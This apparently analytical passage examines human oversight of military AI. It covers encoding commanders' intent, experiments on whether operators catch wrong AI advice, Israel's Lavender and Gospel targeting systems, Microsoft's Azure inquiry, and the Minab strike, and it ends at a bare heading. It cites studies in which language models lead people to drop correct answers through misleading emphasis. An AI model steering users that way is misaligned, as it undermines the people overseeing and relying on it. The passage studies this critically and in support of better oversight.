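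Elise Annett and James Giordano of the US National Defense University propose building the commander's choices into the software beforehand. In Breaking Defense's *Synthesized Command & Control* (2026), they argue that human approval of a strike comes too late, because algorithms may already have positioned forces and ranked targets. Their model sorts a system's behaviour by how quickly it changes. The slow components include the commander's intent and policy limits, and the fast ones are reactions to local conditions. A weighting function, W(f), strengthens or weakens each component to suit the mission and the acceptable risk.

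Annett and Giordano are right about the timing, but their mathematics is unfinished. They define another term, S(f), as the system's resulting behaviour in the text but as supervisory constraints in the caption to their diagram. They also give no method for turning "without disturbing the hospital" into a weight. They extend command responsibility to the way the software is configured, which makes sense if the choices are made there. But few commanders could check a weighting function the way they can read a directive and refuse to sign it, so in practice an integrator might end up deciding what the intent meant.

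### Objections to writing intent down

Devitt raises the most serious objection, that nobody can foresee enough. Decisions near the end of life change quickly, and Devitt cites extensive evidence that advance care directives have no link to the outcomes that matter, though they have helped some patients with dementia. Devitt replies that people can restrict a machine to functions they can plan for, and that it will not change its mind about the agreement. This reply is more convincing for an undersea survey than for a city street. Richard and colleagues draw a similar contrast with driverless cars, whose makers can list suitable weather, roads and speeds in advance. On a battlefield, an enemy tries to create conditions that are not on the list.

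Doing nothing is not always a safe default. Devitt asks whether an autonomous vessel should reveal its position to help a stranded boat carrying Australian citizens. If the commander never considered the question, its settings will determine what the vessel does.

Commanders may also be too busy to write all this. Devitt expects the first directive for a machine to take a lot of work and later ones to draw on a library of earlier documents, and suggests that some officers could specialise in writing them. But reused material may not fit the new situation. The Army took Patriot to the Gulf with assumptions about running times that came from plans for Europe, and an officer who copies last month's directive could similarly include an outdated map of a hospital.

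Commanders may then trust a rehearsed directive more than they should. Simulations contain only what their makers thought of and could reproduce, and in 2003 that did not include Patriot's false missile tracks. Some newer systems also retain memory between sessions, so their behaviour can drift even if nobody changes the software. Richard and colleagues suggest expiry conditions and a named owner for any uncertainty that remains after testing. A directive could record both, along with the software version used in the commander's rehearsal.

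If a language model interprets the directive, the wording becomes a further source of error. Richard and colleagues explain that two staffs could give the same planning system the same problem and get different plans, because each step builds on the one before and small variations accumulate. *The Prompt War* (2025) compared several models' decisions on military intervention and found that their average answers varied widely, though the main influences were much the same. Public support and the chance of victory usually mattered far more than the costs. *WARBENCH* (2026) tested nine models and found that they did worse when combatants were hard to identify, and often abandoned military doctrine when the enemy had an overwhelming advantage.

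Those results are a good reason to repeat the rehearsal with every new model, although newer models have since surpassed the ones tested and the results do not show how a model would handle a directive. Repeating the rehearsal would be hard to fit into the Pentagon's schedule, which aims to adopt new models within 30 days of release.

Engineers can enforce some conditions without relying on the model. Richard and colleagues describe checkers that compare each proposed action with a precise rule and block any action that violates it. A checker could reject any flight path within 300 metres of the hospital, regardless of how the model had interpreted the order. It could not enforce a condition that used the word "disturbing" until somebody had replaced the word with a measurement.

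Devitt, Hepworth and colleagues, and Annett and Giordano report no trials of their proposals. Richard and colleagues reviewed 240 published testing practices but ran no experiments either. A useful trial would give the same intent to experienced drone pilots and, as a directive, to a machine. Both would fly the same simulated patrols, some with surprises, like the tents, that the directive's writers did not know about. The commander would predict the machine's behaviour before each patrol. Each wrong prediction would indicate that part of the intent had not reached the machine or that the commander did not know something about the machine.

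## Experiments on whether operators can tell when a system is wrong

A rehearsal can show a commander how a machine behaves on a planned mission, but during the operation somebody still has to decide whether to follow each recommendation. Psychologists study this decision by giving volunteers a task and an adviser that is sometimes wrong. Volunteers can show automation bias or the opposite failing, algorithm aversion, which means rejecting a machine's good advice despite evidence that the machine is reliable.

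### Two rates instead of one

Researchers need to measure both how often operators accept correct advice and how often they reject wrong advice. Suppose an operator reads 80 correct recommendations and 20 wrong ones (the numbers are invented). The operator accepts 60 of the correct ones and rejects 15 of the wrong ones, or 75 per cent of each. The developer then gives an impressive demonstration, and the operator trusts the software more. The operator now accepts 76 of the 80 correct recommendations (95 per cent) but rejects only 8 of the 20 wrong ones (40 per cent).

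After the demonstration, the operator makes 84 right decisions instead of 75, accepting 16 more correct recommendations but also 7 more wrong ones (12 instead of 5). Measuring only overall accuracy would miss the increase in wrong acceptances. The extra trust is worthwhile only if accepting a wrong recommendation does less than 16/7, or about 2.3, times as much harm as rejecting a correct one. If the recommendations are targets near houses, accepting a wrong one probably does far more harm than that.

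According to *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026), much earlier work on explanations examined whether they increased users' trust, satisfaction or sense that the system was useful. Such studies do not measure whether users can tell when the system is wrong. The hypothetical operator would have scored well on trust while letting more than twice as many errors through.

### Plans, reasons and uncertainty

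Researchers linked to the US Army Research Laboratory have run experiments on "agent transparency", meaning how much of a system's reasoning its display reveals. In *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management* (Mercado, Rupp and colleagues, 2016), volunteers directed several unmanned vehicles. For each mission, the software recommended one plan and offered an alternative. Volunteers completed eight missions with each of three displays. The first showed only the plans. The second added reasons, such as the vehicles' speed and the area they could cover. The third added what the software was unsure of, such as how fog would affect speed. In three of every eight missions, outside information, such as an intelligence report or the commander's intent, made the recommended plan wrong.

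*The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact* (Bhaskara, 2017), a review for Australia's defence science agency, gives the two rates. The first row below follows from the improvements it lists, and the last column combines the rates for five correct plans and three wrong ones.

| Display | Correct plans accepted | Wrong plans rejected | Right decisions overall |
|---|---|---|---|
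| Plans only | 76% | 55% | 68% |
| Plans and reasons | 87% | 67% | 80% |
| Plans, reasons and uncertainty | 89% | 81% | 86% |

Volunteers who saw only the system's plans did little better than the 62.5 per cent they would have scored by accepting every recommendation. Seeing the reasons for a plan helped them judge both correct and wrong plans. Information about uncertainty helped almost entirely with the wrong ones, where a military user most needs help. The extra information did not slow the volunteers' decisions or increase their workload.

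This is encouraging, but Bhaskara notes that the supporting information on the display was always accurate, even when the recommendation was wrong. Volunteers could use that information to check the plan. A language model's reasons can be wrong as well as its answer, and its explanation is then not a reliable check.

In a second Army experiment, reported in *Agent Reasoning Transparency* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017), volunteers supervised a convoy of three vehicles while software suggested detours. Some saw only the suggestion, some also saw a reason such as dense fog, and some saw the reason and the age of the report behind it. When volunteers had information only about the convoy's current route, showing the reason led them to accept fewer bad detours, but adding the report's age cancelled most of this benefit. A volunteer who learned that a fog report was an hour old still did not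 know whether the fog had lifted, and Wright and colleagues concluded that such ambiguity encouraged complacency.

In the next experiment, volunteers could also see what lay along the proposed detour. Explanations of the advice then had little effect on complacency, and differences between individuals mattered more. Explanations seem to have been most useful to people who had few other ways to check the advice.

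Bhaskara reviewed five transparency studies and found no clear answer on how much information a system should show its operator. In one study, volunteers understood the situation better when the display included predictions of what would happen, but not when it also included uncertainty. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, a systematic review, is more favourable to transparency. It concludes that people perform better when a system gives reasons for its proposals, and that a well-designed display need not add to their workload. But the effects vary with the task and the type of system.

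The source of an operator's trust also affects how they use a system. *Using fNIRS to Identify Transparency- and Reliability-Sensitive Markers of Trust* describes an experiment by Hussein and colleagues with a simulated swarm of drones. People whose trust came mainly from the swarm's reliability relied on it more, while those whose trust came from seeing how it worked made more correct rejections. The demonstration to the invented operator would have built trust based on reliability.

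### Nine thousand civilians and 236 cadets

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, studied who is likely to follow advice, whereas the Army experiments tested what a display should show. They recruited about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Japan. Participants decided from a picture whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's forces or to an enemy. They practised five times with feedback, then did ten test rounds in which they had 10 or 7 seconds and some of the aircraft's features were obscured. After answering, most saw a recommendation and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the adviser was an AI algorithm or a human analyst, whether they described it as extensively tested or still in testing, and whether its advice was right.

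People with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answers about 20 per cent of the time after receiving AI advice. The rate peaked at 25 per cent among those with a moderate amount and fell to 16 per cent among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn take this as evidence that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. However, changing an answer is a mistake only if the first answer was right.

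Another of their results bears more directly on whether people can spot errors. Among participants who had done badly in practice, they looked at changes that turned a wrong answer into a right one or the reverse. About half of these changes were improvements among people who knew little about AI, which is no better than chance, compared with nearly 70 per cent among those who knew most.

Participants also changed their answers slightly more often in the harder rounds. The researchers varied the time allowed together with how much of the aircraft was hidden, so the result does not separate the effect of time pressure from that of reduced visibility.

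For *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or under and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer against a guide, cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in 3.9 per cent of trials and civilians in 9 per cent. These are percentages of all trials, including those in which the AI's advice was correct. For trials with wrong advice alone, the researchers used a statistical model to estimate rates of 8.3 and 18.2 per cent.

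Cadets made this error less than half as often. Military training is a plausible reason, since West Point teaches all its cadets about AI and high-stakes decisions, but the study did not compare trained cadets with untrained ones. The two groups also differed in other ways. All the cadets were American and most were men, while the civilians came from nine countries. The civilians had also answered three years earlier, mostly before they could have used ChatGPT. Cadets were much better at the task, scoring 77 per cent in practice against 52 per cent. The gap remained when the researchers adjusted for practice scores, sex, age and knowledge of AI, so none of those four factors easily explains it.

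Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of trials, and infer that training did nothing to reduce algorithm aversion. That figure is probably much too high. The 236 cadets each did five easier rounds and received AI advice in about 44 per cent of them, or about 519 rounds. The analysis covers 516, so it must include nearly all the rounds in which the advice matched the cadet's first answer. Since the researchers counted advice as followed only if the person switched, a cadet who was right, received correct advice and kept the same answer would apparently count as having rejected it. The finding on wrong advice is more reliable, because only someone whose first answer is right can switch to a wrong one, and the cadets, who were better at the task, probably had more chances to make that switch.

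### When the adviser is a language model

In the aircraft experiments, volunteers could compare a one-word recommendation with a picture. A language model also supplies an argument for its recommendation, often with sources. The best recent evidence on how professionals respond to such arguments comes from medicine. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, asked 46 physicians working in dermatology to answer 16 questions each. The physicians first answered alone, then saw an answer from a language model that searched guidelines, textbooks and case reports. They judged whether the cited sources supported the model's answer, then gave their final answer.

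The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent with the model's help. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong. Chanda and colleagues then looked only at cases where the advice could make a difference. When physicians were wrong at first and the model was right, they adopted its answer 64.3 per cent of the time. When they were right at first and the model was wrong, they kept their own answer 64.6 per cent of the time.

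Physicians adopted correct advice 77 per cent of the time when they thought at least one source supported the model's answer, against 34 per cent when they saw no support. But they were also much worse at resisting wrong advice when they thought a source supported it, keeping their own right answer in only 8 of 23 cases, against 23 of 25 when they saw no support.

This result is the clearest sign among these experiments that evidence meant to help people check a system can also mislead them. The numbers are small, and the researchers did not assign good or bad sources at random. A physician already inclined to believe the model may have judged its sources more generously. Still, an intelligence analyst reading a chatbot's answer with endnotes does much the same job. If the report on the Chinese ship had cited a real manifest that seemed to mention nuclear components, its readers might have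 been even less likely to question it.

*Characterizing Rhetorical Misalignment in Decision-Making with Language Models* (2026) reports a similar mix of benefit and harm. Participants' accuracy rose from 45.7 to 57.5 per cent after they read an AI analysis, but all except one of the models also led people to abandon correct answers at a rate the researchers considered more than trivial. One possible reason is that a model can mislead through emphasis without stating anything false, by drawing attention to one striking detail or making one bad outcome so vivid that the reader gives it too much weight.

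People can learn how far to rely on a model if they find out quickly when it is wrong. In the first experiment of *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants saw the right answer after every round and adjusted their reliance to match the model's accuracy within a few rounds. They may still have missed subtler signs that a particular answer was false. The researchers warn that feedback this fast is probably rare outside the laboratory. It is rare in intelligence work, where an analyst may wait months to learn what was in a building or a ship, or never find out.

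Armed forces have also been testing AI planning tools, but often to see how good the plans are. Breaking Defense reports on an Air Force exercise in which software produced recommendations up to 90 per cent faster than people did. Human plans took about 19 minutes and were viable 48 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for the best software's plans. This somewhat overstates the software's advantage, because it compares the best software with human plans in general. Small Wars Journal's *Enhancing Mission Analysis* (2026) reports that instructors at the US Army's staff college compared a staff of 14 students with two students who used AI agents.

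The Air Force's figures do not show whether an officer would notice a bad plan. To find out, the organisers would have to plant errors and count how many the officers caught. In *Responsibly Pursuing Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) for the War Fighter*, Wilcox and Pfaff (2025) criticise Donovan, a generative AI system, for its poor computation and reasoning about geography, so a planted error might be a wrong driving time or a bridge on the wrong river.

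### Whether people can use a warning

A model card is supposed to help readers predict where a model will fail. *Supporting Artificial Social Intelligence With Theory of Mind* describes an experiment by Talone that comes close to testing this. During training, some participants learned how well a robot worked in different surroundings, including near materials that impaired its performance. They were more likely than others to rely on the robot appropriately. For instance, in places without those materials, they agreed with it more often about whether a target was present. This supports including the kind of warning missing from the truck detector's data sheet, one that links errors to conditions the operator can see.

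A general statement that a system has passed its tests is less useful. Cadets in the West Point experiment changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested. Kahn and colleagues regard this as well-calibrated trust, and it was a sensible response to what the cadets had been told. But the researchers had chosen at random whether the advice was right, so the description did not indicate its accuracy. Because cadets pay attention to claims about testing, those claims should be true and specific.

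Specific warnings may also help people keep using a system after it makes a mistake. The US Army's *When it comes to robots, reliability may matter more than reasoning* describes an experiment in which people who saw a robot make one error kept rating it as less reliable even when it made no more errors. Someone who knew beforehand that the robot had trouble near certain materials would have less reason to distrust it elsewhere.

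Talone's participants learned about the robot through training, not from a document. Researchers could test a model card directly by giving it to half of a group of officers and asking the whole group to predict the model's results on, say, 50 described inputs. They would then run the model and compare its results with the predictions. If the officers with the card predicted as badly as those without it, the developer would need to rewrite the card, however complete it was.

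### Volunteers and crews

These results may not apply to crews in combat, because the experiments tested volunteers looking at pictures, none of whom was tired, afraid or under orders. In *Issues in Human‒Agent Communication*, a US Army Research Laboratory review, Barnes, Lakhmani and colleagues (2019) add that each decision in the transparency studies was independent, whereas in war one decision affects the next. Bhaskara could not say whether explanations still help people who are short of time, and a crew with ten seconds may not read them at all.

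Despite this objection, crews might not always do worse than the volunteers. The cadets did better than civilians, and an experienced crew may know its equipment far better than a volunteer who has just learned a task. Stress can also push people towards either trusting a system that is wrong or rejecting one that is right. Patriot crews in 2003 trusted a wrong classification, as their training had encouraged them to. In 1988 the crew of the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification under extreme stress.

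Kahn and colleagues also point out that procedures can produce the same result as automation bias. If an armed force orders its operators to trust a system more than the system's accuracy warrants, an operator with excellent judgement may still pass on the system's errors. An experiment on individuals who are free to disagree with the system will not detect this.

Experiments may differ even more from military use in how often the system is wrong. In Mercado and colleagues' experiment, the software was wrong in three missions out of eight, so volunteers had good reason to stay alert. An armed force would be unlikely to buy such a system. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review which found that people make more automation-bias errors when a system is consistently very accurate than when its accuracy varies. Developers who make a system more accurate may therefore leave its operators less able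 to catch the remaining errors.

Rare errors are hard to study in a laboratory because the experiments need so many trials. If a system is wrong once in 100 recommendations, researchers must show each volunteer 2,000 recommendations to give them 20 chances to catch a mistake. Few volunteers would sit through that, but military operators who use such a system every day may read that many in a few weeks. Their units could plant known errors in routine exercises and record how many the operators reject.

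## Lavender and Gospel in Gaza: conflicting accounts of how targeting software was used

The Israeli army used software to help find targets in Gaza after 7 October 2023, when militants led by Hamas killed around 1,200 people in southern Israel. Unlike the researchers in the experiments on operators, the public does not know which of the software's recommendations were wrong. Israeli intelligence officers told journalists that they had spent only seconds checking some recommendations. The army says that a trained analyst examines every target independently.

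The army's signals intelligence branch, Unit 8200, considered hiring firms such as Palantir but chose to write the software itself, according to a December 2024 Washington Post investigation based on interviews with more than a dozen people. Developers and operators therefore belonged to the same army and had no trade secrets to keep from one another, but commanders still did not always learn where a finding came from.

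### Buildings and people

Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, looks for physical objects such as buildings, tunnels and rocket launchers. The Israel Defense Forces (IDF, 2024) says in an account last updated in October 2026 that the software combines separate datasets and points analysts to objects that are more likely to have a military connection. According to The Washington Post, one of its algorithms searched thousands of satellite photographs for a type of fabric that Hamas used to hide digging. A former officer said the tools did a week's work in 30 minutes.

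Aviv Kohavi, a retired chief of staff, said that analysts used to find 50 new targets a year in Gaza and that the targeting software produced 100 a day. By mid-December 2023, Israeli forces had struck more than 22,000 targets there, according to OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023). The army told reporters that Gospel reduced civilian casualties, while critics called the system unproven at best.

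Lavender, the system that deals with people, became public through *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for the Israeli-Palestinian outlet +972 Magazine and its Hebrew-language partner Local Call. Six unnamed intelligence officers said the software learned the characteristics of known militants, looked for them in surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents, and gave almost everyone a score from 1 to 100. Anyone above a threshold became a potential target. Four of the officers said Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 people, most of them as junior militants. Other programs, including one called Where's Daddy?, then alerted the army when a marked person entered the family home.

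The army replied in April 2024 that Lavender was "not a system, but simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence. In the same statement, reproduced in The Guardian's *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024), it denied using any AI that identifies terrorists or tries to predict whether a person is one.

That denial is hard to reconcile with a 2023 lecture at Tel Aviv University by the head of Unit 8200's data science and AI centre. Abraham obtained footage in which the officer describes a machine that finds dangerous people by their likeness to known militants. "We rank the results and determine the threshold," the officer said, adding that people make the final decisions. Three people also told The Washington Post about Lavender's scores. The army may use the name Lavender only for the database and call the scoring program something else,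 or it may not regard a ranking by likeness as a prediction. Either way, there is strong evidence that Unit 8200 had software for scoring people.

In its longer account, the IDF does not repeat the denial about prediction. It rejects the claim that Gospel and Lavender select targets autonomously, and insists that neither can be the sole basis for a strike. But the officers Abraham interviewed described people approving the software's results with hardly any checking, not software that attacked by itself. *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), an article on the international law blog Opinio Juris, observes that the army does not appear to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale. Most of the disagreement is therefore about what people did with the software's output.

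### Twenty seconds or a full examination

| | Officers quoted by Abraham | IDF | Sources of The Washington Post |
|---|---|---|---|
| What Lavender produced | A score for nearly every resident, and up to 37,000 marked people | Organised layers of existing intelligence, not a list of people to attack | A score for how likely a person was to belong to a militant group |
| Who checked | An intelligence officer, often as a "rubber stamp" | An analyst, then an authorised intelligence officer; a commander decides on the strike | Analysts at a target centre with about 300 soldiers |
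| For how long | About 20 seconds for a junior militant | No time published | Three minutes to five hours |
| What counted as a check | That the target was male | An independent examination of the evidence and of whether the target was lawful | Two pieces of intelligence from human sources, cut to one when the war began; at times only that the target was male, or nothing |
| Civilian deaths accepted | A fixed number for each junior militant, up to 15 or 20 in the first weeks | An individual assessment for every strike | More than in earlier wars |

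Some of these differences may arise because the IDF describes what its procedures require, while the officers describe what they did, mainly in the first weeks of the war. Both accounts could be accurate if the procedures were not followed. But they still conflict over what the army authorized. The officers said that, about two weeks into the war, the army gave permission to adopt Lavender's lists without looking at the underlying intelligence. They also said that it set the civilian allowance in advance for all junior militants. The IDF says that its rules permit neither practice.

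The Washington Post's sources gave accounts closer to the officers' than to the army's. The shortest check they reported took three minutes, compared with 20 seconds in Abraham's report, but their range of times covers Gospel as well as Lavender, and an analyst would presumably spend longer on a tunnel than on a junior militant. They too said that the army sometimes required only confirmation that the target was male. One soldier said that poorly trained colleagues in the Gaza division had attacked people without corroborating Lavender's predictions.

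The number of separate witnesses is unclear. Israel makes it a crime to describe military technology without permission, so most sources are anonymous and some may have spoken to both publications. The Guardian's April 2024 coverage used the same officers' accounts as +972, which had shared them with the newspaper (Fortune, 2024). *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, an analysis from the British defence institute RUSI, concludes that outsiders cannot fully judge the claims unless the army gives access to its systems.

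The size of the list makes short checks easier to believe. If all 300 soldiers at the target centre had worked only on Lavender's 37,000 names, they would have finished in about six hours at three minutes a name, but would have needed 77 eight-hour days at five hours a name. An army that wanted to strike thousands of junior militants within weeks could not have done five-hour checks on most of them.

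Officers checked that a target marked by Lavender was male, often by listening to the person's voice. They reasoned that the military wings of Hamas and Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group, had no women, so a woman on the list had to be an error. This check could catch few errors, because a male police officer or a militant's brother marked by mistake would still pass it.

Some of the officers defended the method. One, whom Abraham calls B., trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. Another thought that a junior militant did not justify an analyst's time and that the army had to accept a margin of error. B.'s argument has some merit, since grief and anger can distort judgement and software applies the same rule to everyone. But consistency only helps if the rule is sound, and the army's evidence for that was a test in which Lavender scored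 90 per cent.

### What the 90 per cent measured

According to Abraham's sources, intelligence personnel manually checked a random sample of several hundred people whom Lavender had selected. They found that Lavender had correctly identified a person's "affiliation with Hamas" in 90 per cent of cases, and the army then approved sweeping use of the system. The army has not published the test.

If the figure held for the whole list, 10 per cent of 37,000 people, or 3,700, were marked wrongly. But the figure is only an estimate from a sample. For an assumed sample of 300, the standard error is √(0.9 × 0.1 ÷ 300), or about 1.7 percentage points. The usual 95 per cent range extends 1.96 standard errors either way, so the error rate could plausibly be between 6.6 and 13.4 per cent, or roughly 2,400 to 5,000 people. A larger sample would narrow the range, but it would not correct the error if the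 test measured the wrong thing.

Because the checkers sampled only people whom Lavender had already marked, 90 per cent is the share of marks that were right, and it leaves out any militants the software missed. The same results could be reported as a far more flattering number. If 40,000 of Gaza's residents were militants, a figure chosen for illustration, wrongly marking 3,700 of the other 2.26 million would be an error rate of 0.16 per cent. A developer could then truthfully report that Lavender was right about 99.8 per cent of people who were not militants. A commander told that the software was "99.8 per cent accurate" would probably demand different checks from one told that "one name in ten is wrong".

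The meaning of "affiliation" matters even more, because Hamas was Gaza's government as well as an armed group, and its employees included police and civil defence workers. Under the IDF's stated rule, a person is a lawful target as a member of an organised armed group, such as Hamas's military wing, or when taking a direct part in hostilities, so working for the government is not enough. In another passage, Abraham describes the remaining 10 per cent as people who were not in the military wing at all, which is a different test from affiliation with Hamas. One of the officers asked whether somebody who helps Hamas without a salary, or who left it years ago, counts as an operative.

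Suppose the checkers confirmed that 270 of 300 people marked by Lavender were affiliated with Hamas, but 30 of the 270 were police officers with no military role. Lavender would have been 90 per cent accurate at identifying people affiliated with Hamas and 80 per cent accurate at identifying members of its military wing. On a list of 37,000, the number of people wrongly marked would rise from 3,700 to 7,400 if only members of the military wing counted as correct.

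A source who had worked with the data science team said that Lavender's training data used the term "Hamas operative" loosely and included civil defence workers and employees of the Internal Security Ministry. If so, Lavender would have learned to treat their communication patterns as suspicious, and would have been more likely to mark civilians who communicated in similar ways. If the checkers used the same loose definition, they would have counted many of these marks as correct.

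According to Ynet, the intelligence unit itself confirmed Lavender's predictions and arrived at the figure of 90 per cent. That is not improper, since few others could have seen the evidence, but the result depends on what the checkers compared the predictions with. A captured membership list would have been a fairly independent test. If they reread the intercepts that had produced the score, an error in the intercepts could have affected both the score and the check. It would also help to know whether the checkers saw the score before giving their own opinion, because people in experiments readily follow a machine's advice.

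B. also said that on days when the army ran short of targets, "we attacked at a lower threshold." Officers were under constant pressure to supply more targets. Lowering the threshold adds people who resemble known militants less closely, and B. recalled that the machine at times began to flag all kinds of civil defence personnel and police. The 37,000 figure was a peak, and it is unclear from the accounts which threshold the army was using during the test.

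In a hypothetical case, if the test found 90 per cent accuracy on a list of 20,000 people, and a lower threshold then added 17,000 people at 70 per cent accuracy, the full list would contain 2,000 + 5,100 = 7,100 people marked wrongly. Its accuracy would be 81 per cent, while officers still quoted 90 per cent. To prevent this, the army would have had to report the threshold and the definition of an operative with the accuracy figure, and test a new sample whenever either changed.

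### Errors outside the figure

Even if Lavender correctly marked someone as a militant, the army could still kill the wrong person. *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems* (Wolf, 2025) separates the legal question of who may be attacked from classifying a particular person and from identifying and locating that person. The reported test concerned classification. Locating people depended largely on telephones, and Gazans often changed or lent their phones during the war. B. said that a militant might give his phone to his son, his older brother or a stranger, that the army would then bomb that person at home with his family, and that most of Lavender's mistakes happened this way. Human Rights Watch (2024) likewise found that four digital tools used by the Israeli military in Gaza relied on faulty data and inexact approximations.

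The figure of 3,700 also doesn't include people near a target. If commanders accepted up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant, as the officers said, Lavender could have contributed to a very large number of civilian deaths even if it never made a mistake. The figure counts people marked, not people killed. The army did not strike everyone on the list, and no public record connects each strike to a score.

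### What reached senior commanders

The Washington Post's account suggests that the army's experts knew about some of the software's weaknesses. An internal audit found that tools for processing Arabic could not process key slang. Hamas operatives often used *batikh*, the word for watermelon, to mean a bomb, and the software could not tell conversations about bombs from ones about fruit. The audit also found that a language tool's predictions were less accurate than a human officer's would have been.

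Even a senior commander who had read the audit would not have known which reports to doubt. An analyst could click through to the information behind a prediction, but the daily reports on potential targets did not indicate whether a finding came from an algorithm or a human source. "Everything was treated as the same," a former senior official told the newspaper. The official doubted that even the person preparing the report knew the difference. This omission was apparently routine in Unit 8200, and it began before the war, whereas in the case of the Chinese cargo ship, one analyst's use of a chatbot was missing from one report.

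The unit had also changed in ways that made a warning less likely to reach top commanders. Under its commander Yossi Sariel, who had written a book on removing the "human bottleneck" in finding targets, it cut Arabic specialists and hired engineers. Engineering and technical staff made up 60 per cent of the unit by October 2023, twice the share of a decade earlier. Former leaders said that junior analysts had once been able to take a concern straight to top commanders and that this habit faded. They partly blame the change for the failure to foresee the 7 October attack, though officers who lost an internal argument have a reason to see it that way. The army says that better tools for compiling information have made its human-led process more accurate and reduced harm to civilians, but it has published no measurements that would let anyone check this.

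### How Microsoft found out

Unit 8200 wrote its own targeting software but rented storage and computing from Microsoft, which gave the American company a partial view of the unit's work. Microsoft ran the servers but had promised customers not to look at what they kept there. Anthropic, by contrast, could not see how officers used Claude because the model ran on the Pentagon's networks.

Early in 2025, press reports and employee complaints led Microsoft to examine whether the Israeli military was using its technology to harm people in Gaza. The company and an outside firm interviewed dozens of employees and read documents. In May, Microsoft (2025) announced that it had found "no evidence to date" that anyone had used its Azure cloud platform or AI services to target or harm people there. It added that it could not see what customers did with its software on their own servers, or what the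 Israeli government did on clouds run by other companies. The review therefore could not rule out that Microsoft's technology had been used to harm people.

On 6 August the Guardian, +972 and Local Call reported that Unit 8200 had been using Azure since 2022 to store recordings of millions of phone calls made each day by Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank. Intelligence from the calls reportedly helped identify bombing targets in Gaza, according to Arab News' *Israel's Unit 8200 used Microsoft cloud* (2025). In *Media response*, the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre records that Microsoft told the Guardian it had "no information" about the kind of data the military planned to store.

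Nine days later Microsoft announced a second review, by the law firm Covington & Burling with help from technical consultants. Microsoft's terms of service prohibit mass surveillance of civilians, but the reviewers were not allowed to open the ministry's files to check for it. They worked only from Microsoft's business records, such as accounts, internal documents, emails and messages. From these they could learn how much storage the ministry used and where, but not whose voices were on the recordings.

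Microsoft found enough in the records to act. On 25 September its president, Brad Smith, told employees that the review had found evidence supporting "elements" of the Guardian's reporting, including the Israeli defence ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Microsoft disabled certain subscriptions held by a unit of the ministry, cutting off some cloud storage and AI services. In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, Smith thanked the Guardian and acknowledged that its sources had information Microsoft could not access because of the company's privacy commitments.

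Privacy does not fully explain the delay. The evidence Smith cited in September came from the company's own records, and if the storage began in 2022, some of those records presumably existed when the first review ended in May. That review covered whether anyone had used the technology to target or harm people. The Guardian's allegation was more specific, that one unit was storing one kind of data, and investigators could compare it with the bills.

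*Microsoft to tighten human rights measures after inquiry* (Davies and Abraham, 2026) also reports that senior figures at Microsoft worried that some employees of its Israeli subsidiary had not been fully open about what they knew of Unit 8200's work. Several employees who managed projects with the unit had served in it or were still reservists. People familiar with the inquiry said it examined whether some felt torn between the company and the army. Microsoft has said that its chief executive, Satya Nadella, did not know that the unit was storing intercepted calls on Azure.

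Microsoft closed the matter in June 2026 with a five-page document, *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*. The factual findings had not changed. The company had given the ministry a chance to show that its use of the disabled services complied with the terms, but the document does not disclose the ministry's reply. It also does not mention that the head of Microsoft's Israeli business had left the previous month. EFF, an American digital rights group that had joined others in asking for the findings to be published, complained that the public should not have to infer a connection between the departure and the investigation.

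The withdrawal was narrow, and Microsoft still supplies the ministry with software, professional services, cloud computing and AI, including translation, and helps protect Israel from cyberattacks. It has not confirmed that stored calls contributed to bombing, and its findings do not connect Azure to Lavender or Gospel. The recordings probably survived, because Unit 8200 appears to have moved them out of the Netherlands within days of the Guardian's story, and intelligence sources said it planned to use Amazon's cloud, according to a report carried by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Amazon did not respond to the Guardian's questions. If the plan went ahead, the records Microsoft's investigators had learned to read were no longer the relevant ones.

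Microsoft has promised to review national security contracts more closely before signing them and to check them periodically afterwards. A contract could require the customer to declare what kind of data it will store and why, which reviewers could then compare with the volume of data on the bill. The ministry could still give a false description. Employees can now report misuse anonymously through a new internal channel, and the company is re-examining how it handles security clearances issued by foreign governments. An engineer in Tel Aviv with an Israeli clearance may be best placed to notice a breach of Microsoft's terms, but Israeli law may forbid the engineer from telling headquarters about it.

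## The public record of AI's part in the Minab strike

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war with Iran, a missile destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab while parents were collecting their children. Airwars, a London research group, puts the number of dead between 157 and 168, according to AP. US forces were choosing targets with the help of the Maven Smart System, a Palantir platform that gathers intelligence and suggests sites to strike, and that included Anthropic's Claude. Within days people were arguing over whether AI had picked the school, and the Pentagon has yet to settle the matter. Outside observers had plenty of physical evidence but almost no testimony from Maven's users, whereas officers who had used Israel's targeting software had described it to journalists.

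### Three suspects in one month

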